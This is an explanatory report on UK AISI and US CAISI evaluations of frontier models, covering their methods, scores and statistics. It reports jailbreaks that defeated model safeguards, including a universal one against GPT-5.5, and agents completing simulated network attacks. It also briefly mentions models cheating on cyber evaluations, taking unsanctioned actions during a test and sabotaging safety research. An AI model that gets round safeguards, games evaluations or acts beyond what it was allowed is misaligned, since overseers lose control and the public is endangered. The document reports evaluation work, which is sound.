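# Published evaluation reports of the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI

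## The two institutes and what they have published

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models and publish some of their findings. Most of their tests look for abilities that could endanger the public, such as breaking into a computer network without help or guiding a beginner through dangerous biology. The companies that build these models run similar tests and report the results themselves, but the institutes do not sell the models they test.

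### Founding, names and powers

Both bodies date from November 2023. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) originated in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before release, as it noted in a progress report. In April the two institutes announced that they would test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models.

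On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It presented the change as a focus on security risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute's later work fits that description only in part. It took up fraud and other criminal uses of AI, but the posts AISI has listed since then also cover chatbots that flatter their users, chatbots that inform or misinform voters, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

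The American change went further, at least in its rhetoric. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tasks he assigned are more sober:

- help industry to develop voluntary standards;
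- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and search the latter for backdoors and foreign influence;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The last two tasks give CAISI an official interest in how American models and standards fare against foreign ones, which a pure measurement laboratory would not have. This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

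The American centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that NIST had posted a notice that it was changing its language as directed. A news agency report of 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre therefore probably changed its name in the two weeks after the order, and almost certainly because of it. Its job stayed the same, and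 its description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the centre's published evaluations carry the name CAISI, so that name is still the more useful one for finding them.

Neither institute licenses models, and both have relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased ones. UK AISI lacks direct regulatory powers, and Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in the summer of 2026, would change that for CAISI. The US government can block a model, but it uses other offices' powers to do so. In 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American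 developer Anthropic. CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days earlier but, by Transformer's account, had little influence on the outcome.

CAISI is also much smaller than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer adds half of a two-year loan to reach $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that sum and the British staff at more than three times the American. Both budget ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. In November 2026 CAISI had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

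### How a test works

The kind of test that takes the least effort to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. One question might be which of four lines from a server's log records a failed login. A program marks the answers, and the score is the share the model got right. On questions with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%. In 2024 AISI described automatically scored sets of hundreds of questions as a common way to assess a model quickly. A benchmark measures what a model knows, but not whether it can act on that knowledge.

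Evaluators test models on agent tasks. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and the scaffold is the software that lets it do so. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. For example, the agent may have to exploit a security flaw in a web server to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Security trainers call this a capture-the-flag task. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the task. Three successes in ten attempts give a success rate of 30%.

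A passing result can be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. If the evaluator checks only whether the booking exists, they will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Someone has to read the record of the agent's steps, which can be enormous for a long task.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a model fails when given only the address of the flawed server and a one-line instruction. The same model then succeeds when the evaluator gives it a terminal, a file for notes and the advice to test each guess. A success in such reports therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with more elicitation.

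One part of elicitation that is easy to quantify is the token budget, the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process and produce on one task. An agent that would need three million tokens to find the hidden string scores zero if its budget is one million. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported that higher limits changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the speed at which the frontier seemed to move. Scores obtained with different budgets are therefore hard to compare, even on the same tasks.

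What a model can do differs from what users can get it to do, because developers add safeguards against misuse. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model itself, so that it refuses, for example, to write an email that tricks people out of their passwords. System-level safeguards operate outside the model. One example is a classifier, a second program that scans the model's answer and blocks it if it contains such an email, which can catch cases where the model doesn't refuse. A user may try to get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, an input designed to defeat them.

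Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do without also having to get around its safeguards. A high score on such a version shows the model's abilities, but it doesn't mean that a member of the public could get the same help from the product on sale.

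How well the safeguards work depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, so anyone can download it, run it without classifiers and weaken its refusals through further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a closed model, which customers can reach only through OpenAI's service or an authorised host, where the classifiers stay in place. The institutes can test an open model without permission once it is released, but they need the developer's consent for early access to a closed one.

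### The evaluation reports

An evaluation report is a document that an institute itself writes and releases to present findings about models, either named or pooled. Much of what the two institutes publish does not fit this definition. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that CAISI opened for public comment on 24 November, is a guideline; "uplift" means the extra ability that people gain from an AI system. Inspect, which AISI made freely available in April 2024, is a software tool for running evaluations. Results in a system card, the developer's own report on a model, do not count either, because the developer controls the text. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, as Transformer notes.

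The main reports up to November 2026 are listed below, based on AISI's and NIST's lists of posts. Both lists leave some items undated. For those items, a range of months runs from the previous dated post, or from the model's release, to the next dated post. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes o1 and the GPT series. DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) are Chinese developers.

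| Date | Author | Models | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | UK AISI | Several leading models | Cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities; safeguards | Technical web post |
| 19 Nov 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint test before release | Technical report |
| 18 Dec 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | o1 | Joint test before release | Technical report |
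| Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1; four US models | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Technical report |
| 26 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Behaviour against the developer's or user's intentions | Web post |
| 18 Dec 2025 | UK AISI | Pooled results of two years | Direction and speed of AI progress | Trend report |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | UK AISI | Seven language models | Multi-step attacks on two simulated networks | Web post |
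| Mar–Apr 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities | Web post |
| Apr 2026 (date of testing) | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability | Web post |
| 27 Apr 2026 | UK AISI | Recent frontier models | Sabotage of AI safety research | Web post |
| Apr–May 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber abilities | Web post |
| May 2026 | UK AISI | Pooled | Growth in the length of cyber tasks that models complete | Trend analysis, web post |
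| June–July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General assessment | Web post |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Distance between open and closed models in cyber | Web post |
| 21 July 2026 | UK AISI | Pooled | Cheating in cyber evaluations | Web post |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber abilities | Joint preliminary assessment |
| July–Sept 2026; 23 Oct 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Agents' unsanctioned actions during one of UK AISI's own tests | Incident report; follow-up post |
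| Aug–Oct 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | General assessment | Web post |
| 28 Sept 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models | Unsanctioned attacks by way of software suppliers, in simulation | Web post |
| 26 Oct 2026 | UK AISI | Leading coding agents | Rebuilding biological AI tools from published descriptions | Web post |

The incident report is a borderline case because nobody planned the events in it as a test of the model's conduct. The table includes it because UK AISI wrote it and it describes what agents did. Some of the institutes' research papers are also borderline because they mainly introduce a new benchmark, which they try on a few models. The table leaves out most of these papers.

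Most of the reports listed from early 2026 on are mainly about cyber abilities. Biology and chemistry, which UK AISI's first report covered, are rarely the main subject again until the last row. Every report that CAISI published without UK AISI is about a Chinese developer's model, although CAISI's task list also covers American systems and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026.

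According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, but some work has appeared since. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a model that did not exist before August. Both concern Chinese models, and no assessment of an American developer's unreleased model has come out since June. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having ceased to publish research, which is too strong if taken literally.

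## The joint tests of unreleased models in 2024

In 2024 the two institutes published three reports on what AI models could do. Developers have long since replaced every model in them. Those models barely got beyond the level of a security apprentice on UK AISI's hacking tasks, whereas by the spring of 2026 UK AISI had seen two models complete a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish. The 2024 scores therefore don't show what current systems can do. The two joint reports are still worth reading for their method, because the institutes explain in them how they derived scores from the tasks and how uncertain those scores were.

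### The British update of May 2024

UK AISI ran its first published tests in April 2024, on five publicly available language models. It had worked with unreleased models earlier, but its *Fourth progress report* (2024) only promises to share more about that work later.

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* calls the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute gave no reason for hiding their names. It may have wanted to avoid pointing attackers to a weak product, but six months later it published equally poor safeguard results for a model it named. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not even know whether the institute had tested the latest versions. They therefore could not compare the scores with a developer's claims about its product.

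For the cyber part, UK AISI used 83 capture-the-flag tasks written for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that its own experts had written and kept private. A model had three attempts at each. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school tasks but made little progress on the university ones. These models did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised published solutions.

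The models did much better on knowledge. On more than 600 open questions about chemistry and biology, most of the models scored about as well as human experts who had web access and up to an hour per question. They were weak as agents. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that take a software engineer less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. UK AISI also tried simple jailbreaks on four of the models, and each complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

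The knowledge scores depend on an automated grader, which is a language model. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.8. Much of the disagreement was about which answers deserved partial credit. The grader rarely accepted an answer that humans had judged wrong.

### Access and division of work in the joint tests

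US AISI and UK AISI published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Their report on o1 followed on 18 December, thirteen days after OpenAI released it. Both developers had seen initial findings before releasing their models.

In both cases, the institutes said they had access for "a limited period" but did not say how many days. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* indicates the pace the institute aimed for. A light, automated round of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Full testing by human experts can take several weeks.

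Anthropic let US AISI use a private version of the upgraded Sonnet that did not refuse requests, and US AISI used it to grade answers to harmful questions. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safety measures OpenAI planned for the public version.

Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks and read the records to find faults in the prompts or tools. They repaired those faults and then ran the full set. The division of work was as follows:

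- **Cyber:** US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. UK AISI used 47 tasks, of which 32 were private.
- **Biology:** US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory problems. UK AISI withheld its own findings from both reports.
- **Software and AI development:** US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program. UK AISI used 14 families of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, about half of them adapted from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.
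- **Safeguards:** both institutes tried jailbreaks on Sonnet. The o1 report does not list safeguards as a domain.

The institutes did not explain why they left safeguards out of the o1 report. Since their copy of o1 lacked some of the planned protections, a jailbreak test would in any case have shown little about the version customers got.

The Sonnet report compares the upgraded Sonnet with the June 2024 model of the same name and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early public version of o1. The o1 report adds the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. The table gives the main scores, with one standard error where the institutes printed it. "Ten attempts" means the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten tries.

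| Test | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet, Nov. | Best comparison model, Nov. | o1, Dec. | Best comparison model, Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, one attempt | 40 | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| US: Cybench, ten attempts | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| UK: cyber, non-expert level, ten attempts | 29 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level, ten attempts | 14 (Nov.), 13 (Dec.) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
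| US: MLAgentBench, average attempt | 9 (Nov.), 8 (Dec.) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| UK: software engineering | part of 14 families | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | part of 14 families | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Most of Sonnet's leads over the comparison models were small. NIST's short public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports as one of its main cyber findings that Sonnet solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. There were 14 such tasks, so Sonnet solved five and the comparison model four. On Cybench, Sonnet's differences from the best comparison models were smaller than the measurement error.

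UK AISI also had people work alongside the model on tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. This showed which step stopped the model, which a score of zero would not. One task required an agent to exploit three security flaws in turn. Sonnet consistently found two of them but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. On an easier task, Sonnet failed to write a working exploit even after testers told it which method to use and gave it an outline of the code.

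In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. US AISI tested skills used in ordinary laboratory work and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. Because the British results were withheld, the public learned almost nothing about the danger that had motivated the test.

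UK AISI tested the new Sonnet's safeguards with a jailbreak it had developed against the old one and left unchanged. On a set of harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, the new model complied with 77.8% on a single attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. UK AISI also checked whether the jailbreak made the model less capable, since a confused answer is less dangerous. Accuracy on difficult but harmless science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the model worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

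US AISI graded answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With any of the four jailbreaks it examined, at least half scored 4 or 5. US AISI used an automated grader that it had adjusted to match staff scores on only 50 answers, so these percentages are approximate, but the conclusion that determined users could get past the safeguards does not depend on their exact values.

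### OpenAI's o1

o1's most striking result was its score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks. One of them, a cryptography problem called Partial Tenacity, shows how the institutes turned attempts into percentages. The fastest human team in the original competition took 65 minutes to solve it. US AISI placed o1 in a simulated Linux computer with security tools and let it send up to 100 messages, each with one command. An attempt succeeded if the model submitted the hidden string within that limit. o1 succeeded in three of ten separate attempts, or 30%, and none of the comparison models succeeded.

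That task adds 0.3 to o1's total for single attempts and 1 to its total for ten attempts. o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) at least once, while the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). US AISI estimated the uncertainty from the spread of results across tasks. For o1 this gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.080, or 8 percentage points.

There is moderate evidence that o1 was better than Sonnet at Cybench, although their error ranges overlap. Both models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved. It solved four tasks that Sonnet did not, though it solved one of them only once in ten attempts. The ten-point gap between the two models is roughly twice its standard error of about 4.8 points. None of the models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

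The ranking was different on UK AISI's tasks. At the non-expert level, o1 solved 79% and Sonnet 90%. At the apprentice level, the institutes reported 46% for both models in their summary, but 36% for o1 in the detailed results. Neither figure supports a general claim that o1 was better at hacking. Its advantage on Cybench came largely from three cryptography problems that no other model solved.

On US AISI's main measure in biology, o1 did about as well as human experts at reading tables and worse in the other four areas. In MLAgentBench, which tests AI development, the average attempt by o1 scored 48%, about the same as Sonnet and o1-preview. A score of 0% matches the program the agent starts with, and 100% matches the best human entry.

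### What a short test can establish

Because a short test leaves little time for elicitation, a capability score from one is best read as a lower bound.

Models in the joint tests scored higher when they had suitable software or several attempts. When US AISI gave Sonnet software for handling DNA sequences, its score on questions about them rose above that of human experts. When US AISI took o1's most frequent answer out of 20, instead of a single answer, the model reached expert level on 33 questions about cloning DNA. In MLAgentBench, o1 averaged 81% when scored on the best of ten attempts, compared with 48% for an average attempt.

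In Bugged Tools, a task family in the British tests, the agent has to solve problems with tools that may be faulty. The older o1-preview succeeded in 73% of attempts and o1 in only 24%. The early copy of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes could only partly work around this, so the score probably understates the model's ability. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests.

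The message limit also mattered more for o1 than for Sonnet. With 50 messages instead of 100, Sonnet's success rate on Cybench would have fallen by less than one percentage point. o1 was still solving more tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so a higher limit might well have raised its score, as larger token budgets did for later models in 2026. UK AISI wrote that time constraints kept it from assessing the "ceiling of capabilities for o1". Its *Early lessons* post admitted that its methods in general were far from reaching the ceiling of models' capabilities.

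The bound applies to the tasks in the test, and a high score can overstate how useful a model is in practice. Cybench is public, so a model may have seen solutions during training. UK AISI found slightly lower success on its private tasks than on its public ones, but it had too few tasks to tell whether exposure to solutions in training explained the gap. Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce its own answer, and scores fell in most categories, partly because an answer that was off by one counted as wrong.

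Small changes in method could change a score as much as a new model did. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on MLAgentBench in November and 49% in December, and its predecessor fell from 46% to 30%. Between the two reports, US AISI had changed the limits on each attempt and doubled the number of attempts. The December averages also cover eight tasks, although the institutes counted nine in the text. The institutes acknowledged that the reported margins of error do not include the effect of such changes. An eight-point difference between two models in different reports is therefore very weak evidence that one is more capable.

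The tests also could not establish how the released version would behave. Both institutes worked with pre-release copies and warned that an updated model might give different results. For o1, they knew of differences before they began testing. Even if the tested copy had been identical to the released version, a failed jailbreak would not have shown that the safeguards worked. With up to 20 attempts per request, one of UK AISI's jailbreaks succeeded on 53% of requests to the old Sonnet and 19% of requests to the new one. Nobody had adapted the jailbreak to the new model, so the drop may reflect a poorly fitted attack rather than stronger safeguards.

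### Criticism at the time

Before any of these results appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had objected that UK AISI depended on companies' voluntary agreement for access and that evaluations could not prove a model was safe. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported both objections alongside news of the May results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), dated 17 May, discusses the role UK AISI should play in AI regulation.

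The institutes conceded that their tests could not prove a model safe. In May 2024 UK AISI wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", and in both joint reports the institutes warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether a model was fit for release. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI argued that outside tests could still check companies' claims, help developers repair weaknesses and warn governments of new risks, even though the science was too young to certify anything. The safeguard results on Sonnet fit the second of these uses, since Anthropic learned of specific weaknesses before release.

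The institutes had a weaker answer on voluntary access. UK AISI pointed to "real engagement" from leading companies. That was true in 2024, but it did not settle what would happen if a company refused access or allowed too little time. The institutes blamed the short testing period for some of the gaps in their findings. In the Sonnet report, they planned longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with developers allowed. CAISI went on testing, but NIST lists no later published report of this form on a closed American model.

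## Simulated cyber-attacks: the 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By early 2026 the leading models often completed the apprentice-level hacking tasks that most models had failed in 2024. UK AISI therefore relied on harder tasks and built simulated networks for models to attack. Its two main cyber reports that spring cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done.

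### The task suite and the ranges

The older of UK AISI's two tests is a suite of capture-the-flag tasks, which had 95 tasks at the time of the GPT-5.5 report. The tasks are divided into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. UK AISI defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience, while an expert typically has ten years or more. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

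A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a model can combine such skills over a long attack. The target in "The Last Ones" is a company network with several machines and segments. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. It measures how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average.

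The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These steps must be harder on average, because models finished the 32-step range first.

### Scores on single tasks

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. Models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two upper tiers, and UK AISI averaged five attempts per task.

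In the GPT-5.5 report, the expert-level scores were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%, but UK AISI may have changed the set of tasks or rerun the model between the reports. The 68.6% figure is better for comparison with GPT-5.5 because both scores come from the same report.

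The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them. All four percentages are consistent with a total of 105 attempts, which could be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Even if the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of more than four percentage points. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Both models lead GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by a much larger margin.

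DigitalToday reported that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and that a human expert might need about 12 hours. The longest task in the suite takes experts about that long. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. The expert-level tasks it failed must therefore mostly be ones that people finish sooner, so the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

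### Complete attacks

UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computer part of that range, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

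The table shows the results UK AISI reported in April and May 2026. The intervals, explained below, are calculated from UK AISI's counts.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones, completed | 95% interval for the true rate | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | None |
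| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | No new result |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 3 of 10 |

The two Mythos Preview rows describe different versions of the model. Anthropic had given UK AISI a newer checkpoint (saved state) of the model. This checkpoint was the first model to complete both ranges, and UK AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A reference to the Mythos Preview result is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

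The two GPT-5.5 rows are harder to explain, because UK AISI gave no reason for the change from two successes to three. The total stayed at ten, so it cannot simply have added attempts to the first ten. It may have run ten new attempts, or repeated or rescored one of the originals. The May figure is more recent, but the difference of one success has no bearing on how capable GPT-5.5 is.

### What ten runs can support

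A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could easily have a true success rate of 20% or 50%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of attempts. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts, and from about 31% to 83% for six.

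The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both Mythos Preview checkpoints could have the same true success rate on The Last Ones. Overlap alone is not conclusive, but Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, also gives little evidence of a difference. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. UK AISI would have needed roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

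The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower three times. But there is little support for the claim that it was twice as good at The Last Ones, or for any ranking of GPT-5.5 against the first Mythos Preview on that range.

A model that succeeds in one of every ten attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A report that a model "did not complete Cooling Tower" is therefore compatible with the model having a modest ability to complete it.

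Even a small sample can show that something is possible, because a single genuine completion proves that the model can carry out the whole attack under the test's conditions. A completion achieved by cheating would not prove this, and in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How the token budget changes the score

The number of attempts affects how precise a score is, but the token budget can change the score itself. UK AISI studied this effect with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran models on some of its private tasks with much larger limits than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where one turn is one step of the agent. UK AISI used a tool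 that condensed the earlier part of the record so that long attempts would not overflow the model's memory.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gave the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so each doubling would add a little over five points. The next five points would require another 50 million tokens, so further gains become expensive, though someone with enough money can buy them.

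McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined the token budget at which models' scores stop improving. They treated a model as having levelled off if its score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between half the maximum budget and the full maximum. On 71 of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. The expert-level scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are therefore probably lower bounds.

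On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because the range was too hard for it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, at a high average that fell short of all 32 steps, so a larger token budget alone might not have added many completions to its six.

The token budget particularly affects long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, which UK AISI published in July 2026, found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long one takes millions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

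The institute also calculated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The finding that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is well supported, but the exact length is uncertain. The longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks. UK AISI had also written in May that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

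These findings make scores from different years hard to compare. On The Last Ones, UK AISI gave the older GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens but gave Mythos Preview 100 million, so part of the apparent progress may come from the larger budget. Holding the budget at the old level, however, hides some of the newer models' progress, because they gain more from extra tokens. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the choice of budget also affects UK AISI's estimates of how fast cyber ability doubles.

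McFadyen and colleagues recommend running old and new models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. This is sound advice, though it requires access to the old models and money to rerun them. UK AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. But a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total cost.

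Irregular proposed accounting for both budget and failure by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with two successes give $50 per success. The figure is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong failing attempts. This cost may be more useful than a success rate for judging the risk of misuse, because an attacker can keep trying.

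UK AISI acknowledged that the March study could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and that the samples were too small for exact success rates. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets brought almost no gain on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Larger budgets may help so much on hacking tasks because an agent can test each idea and see whether it worked.

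### Differences from a defended network

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI also made sure there was a route to full control. DigitalToday wrongly reported that the range simulates real defences.

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even the narrower conclusion matters because many organisations have weak defences, but the range cannot show how many of them a model could break into.

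UK AISI separately tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5's users from mounting such attacks. In about six hours, its testers found a universal jailbreak, which is one that works for many requests. The jailbreak made the model produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

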